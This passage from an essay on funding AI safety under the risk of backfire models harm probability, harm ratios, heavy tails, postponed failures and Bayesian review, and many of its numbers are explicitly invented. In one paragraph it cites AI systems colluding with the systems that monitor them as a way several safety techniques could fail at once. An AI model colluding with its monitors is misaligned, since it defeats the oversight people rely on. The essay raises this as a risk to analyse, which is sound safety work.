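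The best few per cent of outcomes must therefore contribute about 2.8 × 10³¹, while all the others add up to a loss of nearly the same size. The net value is about 4% of the gains. Since the naive estimate also counts harmful outcomes as gains, D is at most about 0.04 for this fund, compared with 0.61 for the AI projects in the 2023 tool. By contrast, the score of the biosecurity fund in the same example drops from 1.1 × 10³¹ to −5 × 10²⁹, so the losses outside its best outcomes are small compared with its gains.

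A remainder of 4% is not very reliable in either direction, because the inputs are uncertain and, as the 2023 tool showed, rare, enormous outcomes can easily change the sign of a simulated average. The estimate is more consistent with the project's expected benefits and harms being nearly equal than with the project being clearly good.

The newer model also doesn't specify how the balance shifts as a fund grows. Rethink Priorities assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, but doesn't distinguish grants that are less likely to succeed from grants that are more likely to backfire. A funder deciding how much to give needs to know which is happening. Suppose the next round of grants is worth 6 units, down from 12. If p has halved and q is still 20%, halving p again leaves a value of 3. If q has instead risen to 35%, another 15-point rise takes it to 50% and the value to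 zero, and any further money does harm.

### Whether a project can be nearly neutral

According to an old argument in online discussions of existential risk, a project's chances of preventing and causing catastrophe should rarely be almost equal. A project with a 0.2% chance of preventing human extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing it keeps half the value it would have without that risk. To lose 99% of that value, it would need a 0.198% chance of causing extinction. The argument's example was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the danger of nuclear war. On this view, it would be strange if the best estimate were that such an organisation is 99% as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. People should support a project that is more likely to help, and stopping one that is more likely to do harm would itself reduce existential risk, so almost every project should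 be worth either funding or opposing.

The arithmetic is correct. With r at 1, D lies between −0.01 and 0.01 only if q is between 49.5% and 50.5%. Yet several experienced people put q for the very long run just under 50%, and a long series of unpredictable events can bring it near 50% without any coincidence. If later events have a probability f of reversing the sign of a project's effect, its discount factor is multiplied by 1 − 2f. A project with a 40% chance of doing harm over the next few decades starts with a D of 0.2. If it then passes through three turning points, each with an independent 30% chance of reversing its effect, D falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.013, which corresponds to a q of 49.4%.

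A critic of the argument objected that people cannot estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which side of the line a project is on. If forced to bet on whether the Nuclear Threat Initiative raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war, the critic would offer even odds. The critic had no idea which way a complete analysis would come out, and was not predicting that it would find a perfect balance.

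Given that distinction, the practical conclusion does not follow. Suppose a funder thinks that all the evidence, if anyone could gather it, would put q at either 30% or 70%, and considers the two equally likely. The funder can be certain that the project is not neutral and still get an average q of 50%, and so an expected value of zero. The funder then has a reason to find out more before choosing. The defender of the argument replied by asking how the critic would bet on thousands of such questions. The reply has some force, because someone who knows anything about a project will rarely think the odds are exactly even. But a slight lean gives only a small D, which may not be enough to act on.

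Funding a project and opposing it also both cost money that could do good elsewhere. In the running example, with p at 0.2 and r at 1, suppose the same money would produce 5 units elsewhere. The project is then worth funding only if 20D is more than 5, which requires a q below 37.5%. Opposing it would be worthwhile only if q were above 62.5%, even if the same money were certain to stop it. If q is between those figures, as the starting figure of 40% is, it is best to do neither.

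### Large stakes and small discounts

The gap narrows as the stakes rise. If B is 10,000 units instead of 100 and the alternative is still worth 5, funding becomes worthwhile at any q below about 49.9%. This is the best case for the fine-balance argument, and it explains how someone can think safety work is barely more likely to help than to harm and still consider it a very good use of money. With the size of the risk corrected, Hassan's total is about $450 million, so a single career would still be worth $9 million if q were 49%.

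Large stakes multiply the error in D by the same factor as D itself. When r is 1, an error of one percentage point in q changes D by 0.02. For the $450 million career, that changes the answer by $9 million, which is its entire estimated value. If q is really 48%, the career is worth $18 million. If q is 50%, the career is worth nothing, and if q is 51%, it does $9 million of harm. No one can currently estimate q for an AI safety project to within one percentage point.

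The result is just as sensitive to the harm ratio, r. With q still at 49%, raising r from 1 to 1.1 lowers D to about −0.03. So if backfires are only a tenth larger than successes, a career's value falls from $9 million to −$13 million.

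## Estimating how large the harm could be

A count of past failures can at best supply q, the probability of harm. The discount also depends on the harm ratio r, which is an average, and a few very large harms can account for most of an average. Suppose that 98% of backfires do half as much harm as a success does good, and the other 2% do fifty times as much. Then

r = 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.49.

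The rare cases contribute 1.00 to this total, and all the ordinary ones together contribute 0.49. If q is 30%, the discount factor is about 0.25, compared with 0.55 if every harm were half-size. If q is 40%, the discount factor is almost zero, compared with 0.4.

A funder who tried to estimate r from past failures would probably get it wrong. In a sample of 20 harmful projects, there is a two-in-three chance that none is one of the very large cases, and the funder would then estimate r at 0.5. If the sample included one very large case, the estimate would be about 3, so no sample of 20 can give an estimate near 1.5. To have a 95% chance of including at least one very large case, the funder would need about 150 harmful projects, which at a q of 30% means finding about 500 projects that had any effect. Estimates of r therefore have to rely mostly on arguments about how harm happens.

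Benefits can be just as uneven. Suppose an ordinary success is worth 1 unit and an ordinary backfire does 0.5 units of harm, but 2% of each are a hundred times larger. The average benefit is then 2.98 units and the average harm is 1.49, so r is 0.5 again. A funder who counted the rare successes but only the ordinary backfires would estimate r at 0.17, and one who did the opposite would estimate it at 1.49.

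### Whether a few projects do enormous harm

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping that do the most good, believe that the value of projects has a heavy tail, with the best projects doing orders of magnitude more good than average ones. This belief is one reason for funding projects that will probably fail, since one success can make up for many failures. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argued that the usual reasons for expecting a few enormously good projects are also reasons to expect a few enormously harmful ones.

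If they are right, a class of projects can do net harm even when almost all its members do good. For example, if 99 projects gain 1 unit each and one loses 200, the class loses 101 units, although q is only 1%. This contradicts an earlier claim by the philosopher William MacAskill that a class of projects is worth roughly as much as its best member.

One of their arguments is that a project's effect is roughly the product of many separate factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes for each of them. Multiplying independent factors spreads the results widely. If each of five factors is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, most of the products are either 0.5 or 2, but one in 32 is 32 and accounts for about a third of the average. The product can be negative only if a factor can be negative, such as a policy's effect on how cautious a company is. In that case, the harms spread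 out as widely as the benefits.

Kokotajlo and Oprea also point out that someone who takes on an important problem may keep a more competent person from working on it. If the problem then goes unsolved, the loss is as large as the benefit of solving it would have been. This is a good reason to expect large harms wherever large benefits are possible, but it implies an r of only about 1. They also argue that before anyone has studied a set of projects, a reasonable person's uncertainty about their effects covers many orders of magnitude, and it is hard to see why all of that range should lie above zero.

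Evidence from known examples is weaker. As *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* notes, people search for unusually effective projects and slowly abandon those that don't work. The projects they know about therefore include some that are far better than average, even if the underlying distribution has no heavy tail. A list of notorious disasters has a similar bias, because people remember disasters. Funders also try to stop projects that are visibly doing damage, which would limit the largest harms, though not those nobody notices.

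Kokotajlo and Oprea suggest that some classes of projects might be harmful overall, such as foreign aid, food aid and billionaires' philanthropy, but none of these is much like AI safety research. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader offered an AI example, saying that the leading AI companies grew out of concern about AI safety. Another replied that without those companies, the same people might be working somewhere with much less of a safety culture. The two could agree that the effect was very large but disagree about whether it was good or bad, so the example supports heavy tails but doesn't show which tail is heavier. These arguments make r = 1 a better default than a figure based only on ordinary backfires, but they don't show that r is above 1.

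### How the current level of risk limits harm and benefit

If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10%, a project can lower it by at most 10 percentage points but could raise it by up to 90. If the chance is 90%, the limits are the other way round. The lower the estimated risk, the larger the maximum possible harm is compared with the maximum possible benefit.

An act could be so drastic that it leads either to certain safety or to certain catastrophe. If the current risk is 10%, r is 90/10, or 9, and the break-even probability of harm is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This equals the current risk because the act is worth taking only if it is less likely than inaction to end in catastrophe. If the current risk were 90%, the same act would break even at a 90% probability of harm.

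Hardly any project has that much power, and for small changes the limits matter much less. To see why, it helps to use the odds of catastrophe, which are x/(1 − x) if its probability is x. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the logarithm of the odds gives a scale that stretches out probabilities near zero and one. Suppose that a success divides the odds by some number k and a backfire multiplies them by k, so that both move the same distance on this scale. If the starting odds are o, then

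r = (k + o)/(1 + ko).

| Change in the odds (k) | Risk after a success, starting at 10% | Risk after a backfire, starting at 10% | r if the risk starts at 10% | r if the risk starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 9.91% | 10.09% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 9.2% | 10.9% | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 18.2% | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 52.6% | 4.79 | 0.21 |

If a project changes the odds by 1%, r is close to 1 whatever the starting risk. The small AI project in Rethink Priorities' tool lowers the risk by at most about 0.0055 percentage points, which changes the odds by much less than 1% if the total risk is 5% or more. The current level of risk is therefore a reason to adjust r for decisions that could change the risk a lot, such as an international ban on advanced AI, but not for an ordinary grant.

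The formula assumes that a backfire moves the odds as far as a success would, which may be false. A project that could lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points could in principle raise it by 90 points, making r 9,000. But in *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he was sceptical that people could change the world enormously by accident, because large changes usually take quite a bit of effort. Anyone who puts r in the thousands should be able to explain how the project could accidentally do that much harm.

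People who think harm is easier than help often point to fragility. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of speakers' arguments about AI risk, records the claim that a complex system works only if many things go right, while a single fault can make it fail. If a good outcome requires ten safeguards to work, and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance of a good outcome is about 60%. Making one safeguard perfect would add 3 percentage points and destroying one would subtract 60, which gives an r of 19. But lowering a safeguard's reliability by one percentage point does as much harm as raising it by one point does good. Fragility therefore raises r for projects that could destroy a safeguard and leaves it at 1 for those that make small changes in either direction.

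These limits apply to the probability of catastrophe, but a project can also change the value of the future in other ways. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* makes this point about benefits. If the risk is 20%, even the best project for reducing it can raise the expected value of the future by only about a fifth or a quarter, but a project that improves the futures in which humanity survives might multiply that value by 5 or 5,000. Similarly, a harmful project could leave the chance of survival unchanged but make a permanent tyranny more likely, and a high current risk of extinction would not limit how bad that would be.

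### Safety measures that postpone a failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures can do harm by delaying a failure until it does more damage. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. She will break a few bones if she doesn't get the chalk but may well die if she does, so giving it to her is a mistake, even though chalk is a safety device.

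The argument about AI rests on three assumptions:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.

It follows that safety measures make the world worse in expectation. The argument requires certainty only that a failure will happen, so it allows for some late failures being mild. It also doesn't apply to every kind of safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

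If the assumptions hold, r could be large. Suppose a late failure does ten times as much damage as an early one, and an early failure would have ended the danger. If the early loss counts as 1, a measure that prevents failure altogether saves 1, while one that only postpones it adds a loss of 9. Then r is 9, and the measure does net harm in expectation unless it has at least a 90% chance of preventing failure.

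Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety takes precision while doing damage does not. They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough. Whether this makes failure certain depends on how the yearly chance of failure changes. If it stays at 1%, the chance of at least one failure within a century is 63%, and it approaches 100% over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds about 2%. Their points suggest that such a steady decline would be hard to achieve, but don't rule it out.

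Developers hope to reduce the chance of failure by combining several safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines conditions that could make many techniques fail at once, such as AI systems colluding with the systems that monitor them. If each of five techniques has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03% if their failures are independent, but 20% if a shared weakness makes them always fail together.

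Another reply is that people can limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary damage control can be worthwhile. But they argue that undoing the effects of a powerful AI system would be even harder than preventing them, and that measures to limit damage may also delay a failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage, just as handles on the rock face would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

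The last reply is that people should consider the total harm instead of the harm from the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should still save it. The first attack will then be on the town and kill fifteen times as many people, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

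The climber's case is different because an early fall ends the climb. An early AI failure would do the same only if people responded by stopping or by fixing the problem. When discussing whether people would learn from failures, the philosophers say their reasoning applies to every new climb. That works for a climber who starts again from the ground, but AI would not become less powerful after a failure unless people made it so.

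A simple model brings these points together. Let c be the chance that an early failure would lead people to prevent a later, larger one, and let a be the chance that the safety measure itself would prevent the later one. Count the damage from the later failure as 1 and the damage from the early one as e. The expected damage is e + (1 − c) without the measure and 1 − a with it, so the measure does net harm if

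c − a > e.

If an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million, e is 1%. The argument depends on assuming that failure is certain, which sets a to zero. Even a 2% chance that the early disaster would prevent the later one would then make the measure harmful. If the measure instead has a 10% chance of preventing the later failure, it is harmful only if the early disaster has more than an 11% chance of doing so.

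Two sources give reasons to think that c is low. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that we may well get no warning that produces an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that the response to a clear warning might backfire, and points to the poor handling of COVID-19. If c is close to zero, AI is more like the terrorist than the climber, and preventing the early failure is right even if the later one is certain.

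The assumption of certain failure is doubtful. One reader of the abstract asked whether it simply assumed the conclusion. In discussing the terrorist example, Cappelen and colleagues say that nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe, since a superintelligent system might simply ignore humanity. Cappelen and Hawthorne later wrote *AI Survival Stories* with Simon Goldstein. It describes four ways that humanity could survive. Two involve a plateau in AI development, and in another, AI becomes extremely powerful but people succeed in aligning it with human values. The paper raises several challenges to the possibility of successful alignment, but anyone who gives it a real chance should set *a* above zero for work that makes it more likely.

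Another reader objected that many safety advocates mainly want to pause AI development, which is more like persuading the climber to come down than giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. The argument is therefore a reason to raise r for work that lets companies build or release more powerful systems, but not for work that slows them down.

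### Reasons to expect smaller or equal harms

Most failed research only wastes time and money, which lowers p but doesn't affect r. When a project does harm by displacing better work, the loss is usually no larger than the good the better work would have done. Rethink Priorities' default of 0.3 and Duffy's range of 0.1 to 0.6 are consistent with this, but both are assumptions.

When asked how his own research might turn out to have been harmful, Christiano said that for people seriously trying to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is typically much more important than the chance that it is net bad. He thought people who worry about a large downside were usually making "a huge quantitative error". Daniel Filan replied that people who set out to create AI might also have been trying to do good, and that their work had a serious chance of being very bad for the world. Since other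 projects in the field resemble theirs, Filan thought an occasional reminder to consider harm was appropriate.

In response, Christiano accepted that extreme caution might be right in biosecurity, where it does seem easier to make things worse than better. He doubted that the same was true of AI, policy work or gathering knowledge that might have some bad side effects. In those areas, he thought the foreseeable harms were unlikely to matter much compared with the benefits, unless the work was predictably pointless anyway.

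Part of his reasoning was about proportions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people work on making AI safe and 10,000 work on making it more capable. One more safety researcher adds 1% to the safety effort. A full-time capabilities researcher would add only 0.01% to the capabilities effort, and a safety researcher who advances capabilities by accident would probably add less. On these numbers, the harm exceeds the benefit only if a 1% increase in capabilities work does at least 100 times as much harm as a 1% increase in safety work does good. Another participant objected that people who are right about how AI will develop, when most of the field is wrong, might advance it as much as a much larger group would, so the harm could be many times larger than an estimate based on head count.

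Christiano made an exception for attempts to gain power or to undermine other people's plans, which would include some policy work. He also thought that about half of well-intentioned actions probably make the world worse in hindsight, because of unforeseeable effects. This is close to Karnofsky's figure for the very long run. But if Greaves is right that such effects cancel out in expectation, they don't change the decision.

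### Setting a range for r

The funder first decides what counts as a success and estimates the average value of a success, B, including any rare successes that would be far larger than the rest. The funder then lists the ways the project could backfire, from ordinary to very large, and estimates the size of each as a multiple of B and its share of all backfires. Multiplying each size by its share and adding the results gives r. Repeating this with optimistic, middling and pessimistic inputs gives a range for r.

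The table shows how this might look for a research project, using invented inputs. As in the running example, p is 0.2 and B is 100, and q is at its starting value of 0.4.

| | Optimistic | Middling | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backfires | 100%, each 0.3 × B | 90%, each 0.3 × B | 80%, each 0.5 × B |
| Serious backfires | None | 9%, each 2 × B | 17%, each 2 × B |
| Very large backfires | None | 1%, each 30 × B | 3%, each 50 × B |
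| r | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| Value of the project | 9.6 units | 6 units | −5.9 units |

Most of the difference between the middling and pessimistic cases comes from the very large backfires, so the funder should spend the most time on those. The funder should be able to explain how a project of this size could cause each one. If nobody can explain it, its assumed share of backfires should be close to zero. As a check, the funder can work out what share of backfires would have to be very large to make the project's value negative. If ordinary backfires are half as large as B and very large ones are fifty times B, that share is about 2% when q is 40%, and 3.7% when q is 30%.

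As with q, a funder who can assign a probability to each possible value of r should use the average rather than the most likely value, which can be misleading. If r has a 90% chance of being 0.5 and a 10% chance of being 10, the average is 1.45, which is enough to remove nearly all the value of a project whose q is 40%.

A reasonable starting range for an ordinary research project with no clear route to a very large harm is 0.3 to 1.5, or 1 if a calculation needs a single number. The lower end is Rethink Priorities' default, and the upper end allows for about one backfire in fifty being very large. A range of 1 to 3 is more suitable for work that would let companies release more powerful AI, or that seeks to defeat other people's plans. These ranges are judgements. A project that could by itself change the chance of catastrophe by several percentage points needs its own calculation, starting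 from the current level of risk.

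## Updating on evidence about the particular project

A starting value of q describes a typical project. A funder who has read a proposal and talked to the people behind it knows more about that particular project, and can raise or lower q using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Revising the odds of harm

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. If q is 40%, the odds of harm are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The funder multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the project is harmful divided by the probability of seeing it if the project is beneficial:

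new odds of harm = q/(1 − q) × P(evidence if harmful)/P(evidence if beneficial).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review approves 80% of good projects and 40% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio for an approval is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. An approval therefore lowers the odds that the project is bad from 2:3 to 1:3, and q falls from 40% to 25%. If harms are as large as benefits, the discount factor D rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the estimated value in the running example, with p at 0.2, rises from 4 units to 10.

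A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, which raises q to 67% and makes the project worth about minus 7 units. Among projects that have an effect, the review approves 64% and rejects 36%, and the average of 25% and 67% with those weights is the original 40%. This check is useful because a review that could only lower q would not be evidence.

A review must distinguish good projects from bad ones very reliably to change q by much. To bring q from 40% to 10%, reviewers who approve 90% of good projects would have to approve only 15% of bad ones. If they approve 80% of good projects but 70% of bad ones, their approval lowers q only to 37%. Funders could estimate these approval rates by giving reviewers old proposals, with the names removed, for projects whose results people now broadly agree on. AI safety has few such projects, so a funder will usually have to guess the rates and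 should try several guesses.

Approval can also change the other inputs. If the reviewers approve 80% of projects that would have no effect, p falls from 20% to about 17%, and the approved project is worth 8.3 units instead of 10. If reviewers notice large dangers more readily than small ones, r will be lower among the projects they approve.

A second approval from an independent reviewer with the same error rates would lower q from 25% to 14%. It would lower q by much less if the second reviewer had read the first review or shared its assumptions.

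### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who is asked only whether a project looks good may never think about how it could backfire. The table turns five of the main ways a project could cause harm into questions.

| Route to harm | Question | An answer that should lower q |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI capabilities | Would a company want the result even if it did not care about safety? | Tests show a safety gain with little gain in general ability |
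| False reassurance | What will developers do after a good result, and what happens if the result is wrong? | Developers will keep their other safeguards |
| Crowding out better work | What would these people and this money otherwise do? | The staff would otherwise leave the field |
| Polarisation | Who will oppose this, and do they oppose it already? | People who usually disagree support it |
| Concentration of power | Who gains control if this succeeds, and who could take it away? | The plan limits whoever gains control |

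The starting value of q already allows for a typical amount of each danger. Almost any project could speed up AI a little or annoy somebody, so a possible route to harm is a reason to raise q only if the project is more exposed to it than most. For each answer, the funder can estimate how many times more common it would be among harmful projects than among helpful ones, and use that as the likelihood ratio.

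Multiplying several ratios is right only if the answers are independent. Suppose two worrying answers each have a ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, they raise q from 40% to 60%. If both reflect the same fact, such as a company's plan to sell the result, the ratio should be applied only once, which raises q to 50%. With r at 1, the project has an expected loss if q is 60% and an expected value of zero if q is 50%.

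The danger that a project will speed up AI capabilities is the easiest to test for, at least in technical research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call an unintended gain in general ability a "capabilities externality". They recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety metric and general performance, such as accuracy at classifying images. A method that improves both may leave people no safer, because more intelligent systems can avoid some failures but make others more damaging. In their example, more accurate image classifiers also tended to be better at detecting anomalies (inputs unlike those a system was trained on), but some methods improved anomaly detection with hardly any gain in accuracy.

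The label on a piece of research is therefore a poor guide to its net effect on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training a model to be truthful can also make it more capable, because much of truthfulness is ordinary accuracy. They suggest working on honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) instead. Training models on people's preferences can also make them more capable, they argue, because people prefer smarter models. Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway.

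Polarisation is harder to measure. In the interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Karnofsky said he had heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed someone important. References from people outside the project's circle might reveal whether its staff have done this. To judge crowding out, the reviewer has to know what else the same staff could do.

Some questions depend on disputes that no amount of information about the project will settle. *Quotes* also includes a November 2025 interview with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She said that keeping the number of leading AI developers small would help them coordinate and make them easier to regulate, but would also give a few companies control of an extremely powerful technology. She thought that small groups with that much power had historically been very bad for everyone else. Wiblin,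 her interviewer, noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2.

To see how this disagreement affects q, suppose that a policy removes a tenth of the risk of losing control of AI but adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad permanent tyranny. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the policy lowers the total risk by 4 points. If it is 0.1%, the policy raises the total risk by almost a full point. The two effects cancel out at 10%. A reviewer's approval of such a policy mostly shows that the reviewer puts the risk of losing control above 10%, and a funder who already knows that learns little from the approval.

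Reviewers could add other routes to harm, such as harming AI systems that turn out to have welfare, or making future systems hostile by treating them as adversaries. No list will include the harms nobody has thought of, so finding none of the listed harms should not lower q to nearly zero.

### When solving a visible problem does harm

A more specific question for the reviewer is whether leaders are waiting for the project's problem to be solved before they release an AI system. Wei Dai warns that solving such a problem brings the release forward and leaves less time for obscure problems. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai adds that research on a problem can change from beneficial to harmful partway through, if somebody makes the problem visible to leaders while other problems remain obscure. A favourable review can therefore go out of date even if the project hasn't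 changed.

Dai concludes that the most valuable work is making obscure problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Making them visible gives leaders a reason to wait, and a solution to a problem they don't recognise may never be used in a released system.

The argument depends on leaders waiting, and several people who replied to Dai doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the notorious "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok. Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If leaders would release the system regardless, solving a visible problem removes a fault that the released system would otherwise have had.

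Suppose that a solution lowers existential risk by one percentage point if leaders would not have waited for it, and brings release forward by three months if they would have. McAleese's estimate that a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by about one point implies that losing three months raises it by about 0.25 points. Here q is the probability that leaders would wait and r is 0.25, so the break-even probability is 1/1.25, or 80%. If the solution brings release forward by nine months instead, the break-even probability is 57%. Dai could be right about problems that are actually holding up a release, but leaders may understand a problem without delaying a release because of it. The reviewer should therefore ask whether any company has delayed a system because of the problem.

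Dai also reports Paul Christiano's counterargument that some obscure problems can't be solved until people have solved more visible ones. Christiano's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Learning to align today's models this way might build the knowledge needed to align much more capable ones. Dai replied that there may be even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter, also citing RLHF, argued that progress on visible problems often makes the obscure ones worse, regardless of its effect on the release date. If so, r is larger than in the calculation above.

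### Combining a prior with a noisy estimate

The evidence so far has been a simple answer, such as an approval, but often it is an estimate of how much good the project will do, and the funder has to decide how far to believe it. Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate should move people only part of the way from what they believed before toward the estimate. He gave the example that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5.

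Suppose that before seeing the estimate, the funder's beliefs about the project's value follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is x, and its error is also normal, with a mean of zero and standard deviation t. The revised, or posterior, beliefs are then normal too, with

mean = (m/s² + x/t²)/(1/s² + 1/t²)

variance = 1/(1/s² + 1/t²).

The updated mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. The chance of harm is the share of the updated distribution below zero. This includes very small harms as well as large ones, because the model has no separate category for projects that do nothing.

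If a prior has a standard deviation of 1 and a 40% chance of harm, its mean must be about 0.25. Suppose the funder then receives an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. The prior gets four times as much weight as the estimate, so the posterior mean is (4 × 0.25 + 3)/5, or 0.80. The standard deviation falls to 0.89, and the chance of harm falls to about 18%. The expected value has more than tripled, but it is still only about a quarter of the estimate.

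The evidence also reduces the expected size of the harm if the project does turn out to be harmful. Under the prior, the average harmful outcome is about 0.8 times as large as the average beneficial one. After the update, this ratio falls to about 0.45, because the whole distribution has shifted towards benefit. A funder who reduced q to 18% but left r at 0.8 would be too pessimistic.

The next table shows how an estimate of 3 changes three priors, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each cell gives the posterior mean and then the posterior chance of harm.

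| Error in the estimate | Prior chance of harm 40% (mean 0.25) | 50% (mean 0) | 60% (mean −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.45, under 0.1% | 2.40, under 0.1% | 2.35, under 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.63, 1% | 1.50, 2% | 1.37, 3% |
| 2 | 0.80, 18% | 0.60, 25% | 0.40, 33% |
| 4 | 0.41, 33% | 0.18, 43% | −0.06, 53% |

If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean is x × s²/(s² + t²). The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so the prior can shrink a positive estimate almost to nothing but can never make it negative. If the prior mean is negative, a large enough error in the estimate can make the posterior mean negative too. In the last column, an estimate of 3 becomes a small expected loss once its error is more than about 3.4.

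Karnofsky's own examples used a prior centred on zero. In one of them, the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself. With a prior standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 if X is 10 and 0.001 if X is 1,000. Bigger claims on equally poor evidence therefore have lower adjusted values, but never negative ones. If the prior mean is −0.25 instead, an estimate of 10 has an adjusted value of −0.15. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that safety work is usually harmful should therefore not be persuaded by a rough calculation showing an enormous benefit.

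GiveWell also criticised people who cut an optimistic estimate to 10% or 20% of its value because it seemed too high. The right reduction depends on how noisy the estimate is, how firm the prior is and how far apart the two are, and people who choose a figure by feel ignore all three. Only multiplying a rough naive estimate by D has a similar problem, because D allows for harm but doesn't correct any exaggeration in p or B.

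The width of the prior is a judgement too. If the chance of harm stays at 40% but the prior standard deviation is 0.5, an estimate of 3 with an error of 2 gives a posterior mean of 0.30 and a 27% chance of harm. If the standard deviation is 2, the same estimate gives 1.75 and 11%. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, called the log-normal distribution (one that is normal on a logarithmic scale) a very useful approximation for the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries, but noted that it goes wrong at the lower end because some programmes do net harm. A log-normal distribution has no negative values, so anyone who uses one as a prior for AI safety implicitly sets q to zero. A normal prior treats extreme values as rare, so if a few projects are enormously good or bad, it will discount reliable evidence about them too heavily.

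### How often estimates get the sign wrong

Medicine has a large body of evidence on how often careful estimates get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a Type S (sign) error, and they call exaggerating the size of an effect a Type M (magnitude) error. They were mainly concerned with statistically significant results. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is 0.05 or less, meaning that if the treatment did nothing, a result at least that extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time.

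*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) analyses 23,551 trials to see how often this happens in practice. Nobody knows the true effect in each trial, but an estimate is the true effect plus random error whose typical size is known. The paper therefore works backwards from the spread of the estimates to the spread of the true effects, and calculates how often an estimate and the true effect would have different signs.

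| P value | Share of trials | Estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 11% | Under 1% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 21% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 6% | 48% |

The estimated effect had the wrong sign in 2% of significant results and 29% of the others, or about 21% of all trials. The estimated sizes were less reliable than the signs. Among results with P values between 0.01 and 0.05, half overstated the effect by at least 56%.

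An estimate of 3 with an error of 2 corresponds to a P value of about 0.13. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) gives figures for nearly twice as many medical studies, and these imply that about an eighth of such results have the wrong sign. The 18% in the earlier example is higher because its prior is narrower relative to the error. The paper also gives the chance of a wrong sign as judged by someone who relies on the data alone, treating every possible effect as equally likely beforehand. At a P value of 0.05, that person would expect the wrong sign 2% of the time, while the record of past studies suggests 7%, so they would be overconfident about the sign.

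These error rates depend on a model of the true effects. Schimmack (2024), in *Are 2% Sign-Errors in Clinical Trials a Statistical Crisis in Science?*, objected that van Zwet and colleagues had assumed there was no large group of treatments with effects at or near zero. A model that includes such a group fits the same data equally well and implies that 10% of the significant results are false. Schimmack put the maximum at 14%. But his figures count treatments that do nothing as errors, and q excludes projects of that kind. His objection is therefore mostly a reason to lower p, and the original 2% is closer to what q measures.

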